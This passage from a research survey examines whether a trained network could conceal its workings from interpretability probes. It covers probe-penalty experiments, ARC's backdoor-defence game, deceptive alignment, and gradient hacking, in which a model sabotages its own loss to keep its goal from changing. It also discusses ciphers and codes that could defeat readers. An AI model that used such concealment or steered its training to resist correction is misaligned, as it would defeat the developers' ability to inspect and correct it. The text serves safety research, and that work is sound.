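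Surprisingly, toxicity became hardest to detect when no probe was involved in training. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on a probe's preferences encourages it to keep the features the probe uses. A simpler explanation may be that the classifier-trained model, which wrote the fewest toxic responses, was left with borderline cases that are hard for any probe to separate. The experiment also used a single training run per condition, measured toxicity on only 100 prompts and gave noisy results. It gives reason to doubt that training on outputs is automatically safe for probes, but is too weak to show that training with probes is safer.

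Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, applied less pressure still. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They put a linear probe inside a reward model, a separate network that rates responses, and subtracted its score from the rating:

new rating = R − λS

where R is the original rating and S the probe's sycophancy score. A language model then wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback on a poem, and the researchers kept the one with the highest rating. They measured how much more often the feedback became positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. Choosing from more responses widened this gap under the original rating and narrowed it under the new one.

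This procedure changed neither network's weights, so sycophancy remained as detectable in both as before. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether training would hide it. Choosing among 32 responses can only exploit errors that the probe already makes on ordinary text, which is much weaker pressure than thousands of weight updates.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Byrnes's separation in a real language model. It used probes to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. One pair of probes found doubtful claims in the long answers of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim, and another pair of probes rewarded good retractions and corrections. All the probes had learned to imitate the judgements of a larger model, most of which that model made with access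 to web search. Over the first 300 training steps, computing rewards with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the larger model.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processed the new model's text, so rearranging the new model's own internals would not have affected its reward. The new model could have gamed the reward only by writing text that misled the probes on the frozen copy.

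After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from corrections and their effect on the text that followed. The probes chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

Prasad and colleagues then ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. When they used these scores to choose among attempts, the rates of successful correction and retraction were essentially the same as with the frozen copy. This is good evidence that the old probes still ranked responses correctly. The frozen probes in the September study did not work as well as alarms. However, the evidence comes from one training run, and the model had little reason to conceal the property being probed. Learning to correct mistakes was apparently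 easier than fooling the probes, which is the condition Nanda considers favourable. Prasad and colleagues warn that further optimisation might reverse this.

Researchers don't yet know whether using a probe's output as a reward is safer than training the model with gradients that pass through the probe. With rewards, a model can only learn to evade the probe by trial and error, which should be slower. But gradients through one probe may teach the model to evade only that probe, and some researchers suspect that evasion learned from rewards would also work against other probes. None of these experiments compares the two methods on the same model, with the same probe and the same amount of training.

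## Whether a network could conceal its workings from every reader

The experiments with probe penalties tested only fairly simple readers. The strongest grade of concealment defeats every efficient reader, even one with full access to the weights and activations. Cryptography implies that some functions can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection would find. It does not establish which kinds of function can do this or whether training would ever produce one.

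### A game between an attacker and a defender

A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger and normally almost everywhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognize the trigger. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies the theory of AI alignment. Their functions take n bits and output 0 or 1, and belong to a class F, such as all decision trees up to some size. The game goes as follows:

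1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D supplies the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f\* from F. It must differ from f at x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of the inputs from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*, and has to tell which.

The defender sees a complete description of the function and can draw random inputs together with the function's outputs on them. The attacker knows the defender's method. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

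For a neural network, the defender could run the input through the network and compute every activation. Any probe or sparse autoencoder that uses only this information is therefore a possible defender, and a proof that no efficient defender can win covers all of them. The proof doesn't cover readers with extra information, such as an older copy of the network.

The defender receives a particular input because earlier work showed that backdoors can be undetectable to a defender who has none. The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases identical. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x\* in advance could start with the function that outputs 1 at x\*, then alter it to output 1 at another random input instead. In both cases the defender would see a random function from F and an unrelated random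 input, so no method could do better than guessing.

### When the defender can win

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on the *VC dimension* of F. This is the size d of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if the altered function differs from the original on far fewer than 1 in d inputs. If it can differ on about 1 in d, the attacker can pick d equally likely inputs that F can label in every way, and change the label of one. Every labelling of these inputs is in F, so the altered function looks as ordinary as the original.

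The defender's winning method is to learn the function again:

1. Draw about m = 1/(5ε) inputs, labelled by the function received.
2. Learn a function from these examples and use it to predict the label of the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with new examples and take a majority vote.
4. Raise the alarm if the vote disagrees with the label that the received function gives.

With this m, each round has at most a 1 in 5 chance of including an input on which f and f\* differ. The other rounds learn only from the original behaviour, so they usually predict the original label. With enough rounds, the defender loses with probability at most about 3d/m. If d = 100 and ε is one in a million, m is 200,000 and the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time.

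The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also define *efficient* defendability, which requires a method that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, and only has to work when ε is small enough. They prove three results about it:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the class is efficiently defendable.
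- The converse is false, at least if programs can consult a shared random function. Some classes are then efficiently defendable although no efficient algorithm can learn them.
- The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave the same way, no efficient procedure can tell their rewritten versions apart. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) notes that most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible, and concludes that ordinary analysis of finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

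A neural network can be written as a circuit, so no efficient defence works for every possible network. But the theorem shows only that an attacker can find some circuits that defeat the defender, not that trained networks resemble those circuits. The circuits can also be larger than the originals by any polynomial factor, which could make them far too large for a practical model.

### Looking at the mechanism

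Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can detect triggers in trees of polynomial size just by checking whether the input reaches an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and f\* differs from f on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs. The trigger reaches a leaf at depth j in the original tree and a leaf at depth k in the altered one. At least 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺ᵏ⁾ of all inputs reach both leaves, and f and f\* disagree on all of them, so j + k must be at least 60. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 random inputs reach a leaf deeper than 20 in the original tree, so j is almost always 20 or less, and k is then at least 40. At most about one in a billion random inputs reaches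 depth 40 in the original tree, so the defender can safely treat any input that reaches that depth as suspicious.

This defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it *mechanistic* because it examines how the function computes its answer. Researchers attempt something similar for neural networks with circuit analysis.

Such defences can still miss a trigger. A defender might check whether any gate in a logical formula receives a normally rare combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active almost only on the trigger, so a defender may have to find the right form first. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows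 only with the logarithm of their size, are efficiently defendable.

### Must surprising behaviour have an explanation?

Even if inspection can fail in the worst case, a network's surprising behaviour might always have an explanation that someone could check. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar informal principle, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture.

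It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. For a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- whenever C has property P, V accepts C together with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C
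- for 99% of randomly chosen reversible circuits, V rejects every π of that length

The string π plays the role of the explanation, and V checks it.

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. With n = 10, about a million of the 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros. If we treat the circuit as a random reordering of all 30-bit strings, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of having none, as P requires, is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has P, because it turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture implies that every circuit with P has a checkable feature that most random circuits lack.

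An explanation can be much weaker than a proof, since V may accept some circuits that don't have the property. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. On average, there is only one case where both the input and output end in n zeros, so the chance that there are none is about 1/e, or 37%. V will probably have to accept "the first n bits don't change" as an explanation, even though P is often false for such circuits. If the 99% in the conjecture were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

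Much of the support for the conjecture comes from experience. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano argues that people have eventually understood the surprising results of essentially every computational experiment in mathematics and physics. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, also reports experiments with small reversible circuits built to have property P, where looking at the circuit made it obvious why the property held. Small circuits have little room for a hidden reason, though, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

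Some unlikely facts need no explanation, however. Hilton notes that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so about ten of those should have a property that occurs by chance 1% of the time. The principle applies when coincidences are much more common than expected by chance. Hilton also says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out not to be rare among random reversible circuits.

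In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a former ARC intern raises two objections to the conjecture. The first is that the reasons behind some circuits' behaviour may stay mysterious, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof. The conjecture partly avoids this because it requires evidence instead of proof, but ARC expects that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove the conjecture even if it is true. The second objection is that a reason may exist but be impossible to guess without a secret key.

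That second objection limits how useful the conjecture could be to a reader, but doesn't refute it. The conjecture requires only that π exist, not that anyone can find it. A person who disguised a circuit might know its explanation while nobody else could compute it. So the conjecture and the theorem about circuits can both be true.

Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but puts the chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable at less than 50%. An explanation might also be of no use to a human reader. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Competing with sampling* allows for an explanation as large as the network and just as hard to understand, which an algorithm would use to estimate how the network behaves. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that such estimates clearly beat running the network on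 random inputs when the network is wide and has random weights. Random networks have no learned structure, so the harder problem of explaining what trained networks have learned remains.

Researchers also disagree about what needs explaining. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, points out that "Obama" follows "Barack" simply because it does in the data. A method allowed to accept some regularities without explanation might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" and miss deception. In a 2026 reply, ARC proposed to take only simple facts about the data as given and to explain everything the network computes from them. On this view, a model's good behaviour is far too complicated to take as given. ARC has not yet tested this on a trained network.

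### The argument that a network could become unreadable

These theories describe what is possible for functions in general. To conclude that a trained network could make itself unreadable, someone would have to defend five premises:

1. The network's function leaves room for different internal codes.
2. Something selects a hidden code over a readable one.
3. The hidden code defeats readers that people refit to it.
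4. The network keeps its performance and robustness.
5. Comparison with *checkpoints*, the copies that developers save during training, doesn't reveal the change.

All five claims must hold for the same network and the same readers. Showing this is harder than defending each claim separately, because a code that defeats stronger readers usually requires more resources.

Many internal codes can serve the same function, which supports the premise that a network has room to make its workings unreadable. But the changes that leave a transformer's function exactly the same are mostly linear or reorder its parts, and a reader refitted to the changed network can usually undo them. To be unreadable to a better reader, the network would have to compute its answers differently. The theorem about circuits implies that suitable computations exist for some functions, but nobody has shown that a language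 model's function is one of them.

### Training pressure

A hidden code could come from training itself, from an outside adversary or from the network's own conduct.

If developers penalize what a reader detects, training can select a hidden code, but the penalty only covers the readers used in training. In experiments so far, a refitted probe could still read the penalized property. A code that defeats every efficient reader would also be hard for gradient descent to find, because gradient descent works by small improvements and a partly formed code may hide nothing. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation in their proof, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

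Without such a penalty, it isn't clear why training would favour hidden codes. Cammarata reports that when researchers first studied the image classifier InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. The changes were meant to help deep layers learn, and the readability was a side effect. This is evidence against a general tendency towards hidden codes, but weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because nearly every neuron could have a clear main function while a few of them together produced something unusual on one input in a million.

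### An outside adversary

Someone who can edit a network's weights can insert a hidden code directly, without relying on training to find one in small steps. The backdoor game describes this situation, which is the only one of the three where theory directly supports concealment from every efficient reader.

However, an adversary has to get the altered network into use, and the defender may have more information than the game allows. A developer who still has the original weights can compare them with the altered ones. The developer could also train a new network on the altered network's outputs for ordinary inputs, much as the defender in the game relearns the function. The new network would be unlikely to learn behaviour that those inputs never trigger.

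Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model cooperates when there are signs that it is in training and does not cooperate otherwise. Retraining works less well against this behaviour than against a backdoor inserted by an attacker, because if ordinary training produced the behaviour once, it could produce it again. The analogy is also imperfect because an attacker in the game must cope with a random trigger, a condition that nothing imposes on a trained model.

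### Gradient hacking

A network's own behavior could also select the hidden code. *Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) uses its title term for a deceptively aligned model acting in ways that cause gradient descent to change it in a particular direction. In its example, developers can afford to run their interpretability tools only once, after training. A model that reasons about deceiving them would fail this inspection. But if it could steer its own training, it might become a model that behaves the same way automatically, with no deceptive reasoning to detect.

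A model could influence how training changes its weights without editing them itself, because gradient descent follows the loss, and the loss depends on what the model outputs. Hubinger suggests that a model could check whether its goal had changed and perform very badly if it had. Any small change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would avoid it.

A simple loss shows both why this might work and why it might not last. Let θ measure how far training has moved the model's goal from 0, its current value, towards 1, the value that training rewards. Let c ≥ 0 be the strength of the sabotage, and let the loss be

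(1 − θ)² + c|θ|

Training starts at θ = 0 and c = 3. A small increase in θ lowers the first term at a rate of 2 and raises the second at a rate of 3, so training pushes θ back to 0. At exactly θ = 0, changing c has no effect on the loss, so training leaves the sabotage in place. But real training takes steps of finite size on random examples, which keep knocking θ slightly away from 0. The gradient for c is then |θ|, which is positive, so training lowers c, which weakens the sabotage. Once c falls below 2, θ starts to move towards 1.

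The main objection to gradient hacking is that the check is part of the network, and training tends to remove parts that raise the loss. In the comments on Hubinger's post, one critic similarly argued that if the check had a fixed threshold, ordinary training steps would eventually cross it. A network with a perfect score would have no gradient to remove anything, but *Thoughts on gradient hacking* argues that this case hardly matters, because advanced AI systems will train in environments too complex for a perfect score.

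A network also has little access to its own weights. To steer training reliably, it would have to predict how its outputs affect billions of weights it can't inspect, on examples it doesn't choose. Reinforcement learning gives it more influence because its own outputs become the training data. But that influence acts most directly on behaviour. Using it to produce an internal code that a particular reader can't detect would be much harder.

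Attempts to build examples of gradient hacking have mostly failed. Another commenter on Hubinger's post had trained a classifier to mislabel one handwritten digit in a way meant to leave almost no gradient for correcting the mistake. Further training corrected it anyway, though the commenter had not tried very hard to prevent this. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) also reports failed attempts to construct toy gradient hackers by hand. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes a long group discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. These failures are some evidence that gradient hacking is difficult, but people designing small networks by hand may miss what a much more capable model could do.

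A network might conceal its workings without planning to. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) discusses circuits as units of selection, some of which might survive training because they happen to resist change. The essay concludes that this idea makes no clear predictions until researchers can say what counts as a circuit, and that different answers lead to very different predictions.

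### Defeating a refitted reader

No linear probe can read an XOR code, and no efficient reader can read a secure cipher without the key. But the network has to decode hidden information before using it, and a reader can look for the decoded form. The theorem about circuits implies that this doesn't always help, since the defender in the game can also see every intermediate value and still can't tell when the altered behaviour is in use.

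The practical question is whether training produces anything close to this. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable were weakening in pre-release tests of frontier models, some faster than expected. The monitors it discusses read an agent's actions and written reasoning, so the finding isn't evidence that models conceal anything in their activations. The natural language autoencoder results for Claude Opus 4.6 are some evidence against such concealment, since the model's activations revealed suspicions that its text left out.

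### Keeping performance and robustness

Rotating the residual stream disguises a model's internals without changing its outputs or its sensitivity to noise in the weights. A model can also disguise information by encoding it as an XOR, which takes only two neurons to decode. A reader can defeat both disguises if it is refitted to the disguised model.

Stronger methods of concealment are likely to be more fragile. A good cipher scrambles its output completely if one bit of the input changes, whereas activations are approximate numbers that developers often round to save memory. A network would therefore need extra machinery to keep its hidden values exact. Later fine-tuning could damage this machinery, which would also take up capacity that training could otherwise use to lower the loss. An outside adversary can tolerate these drawbacks more easily, because the altered network only has to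 work well enough for someone to use it.

### Comparing checkpoints

A network's internal code changes during training even without any pressure to hide, so a deliberate disguise might look like normal drift. Someone who downloads a finished model may have no earlier version to compare it with, and a developer who inspects a model only once faces the problem in Hubinger's example.

Hubinger's solution is to run interpretability tools throughout training. This makes a gradual disguise easier to track, because each update changes the network only a little. A reader that works at one checkpoint can help label activations at the next, so developers can refit it before the encoding has changed much. The work involved depends on how often they refit it, and each refit adds some risk of error.

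Knowing how a network was made can also reveal what it would otherwise conceal. Christiano and colleagues note that their defender could easily find the trigger if it had the right information about how the attacker altered the function. Developers have all the training data and can save as many checkpoints as they can afford, so they may be much better placed than that defender. ARC now plans to record new structure as training adds it to the weights, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes such monitoring as necessary for probes that hold up against an adversary.

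Checkpoints help less if a behaviour was hard to read from the moment it formed, because developers then have no earlier reader to update. They would have to recognize the new structure without knowing what it does. In the same post, ARC acknowledges that its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to predict behaviour.
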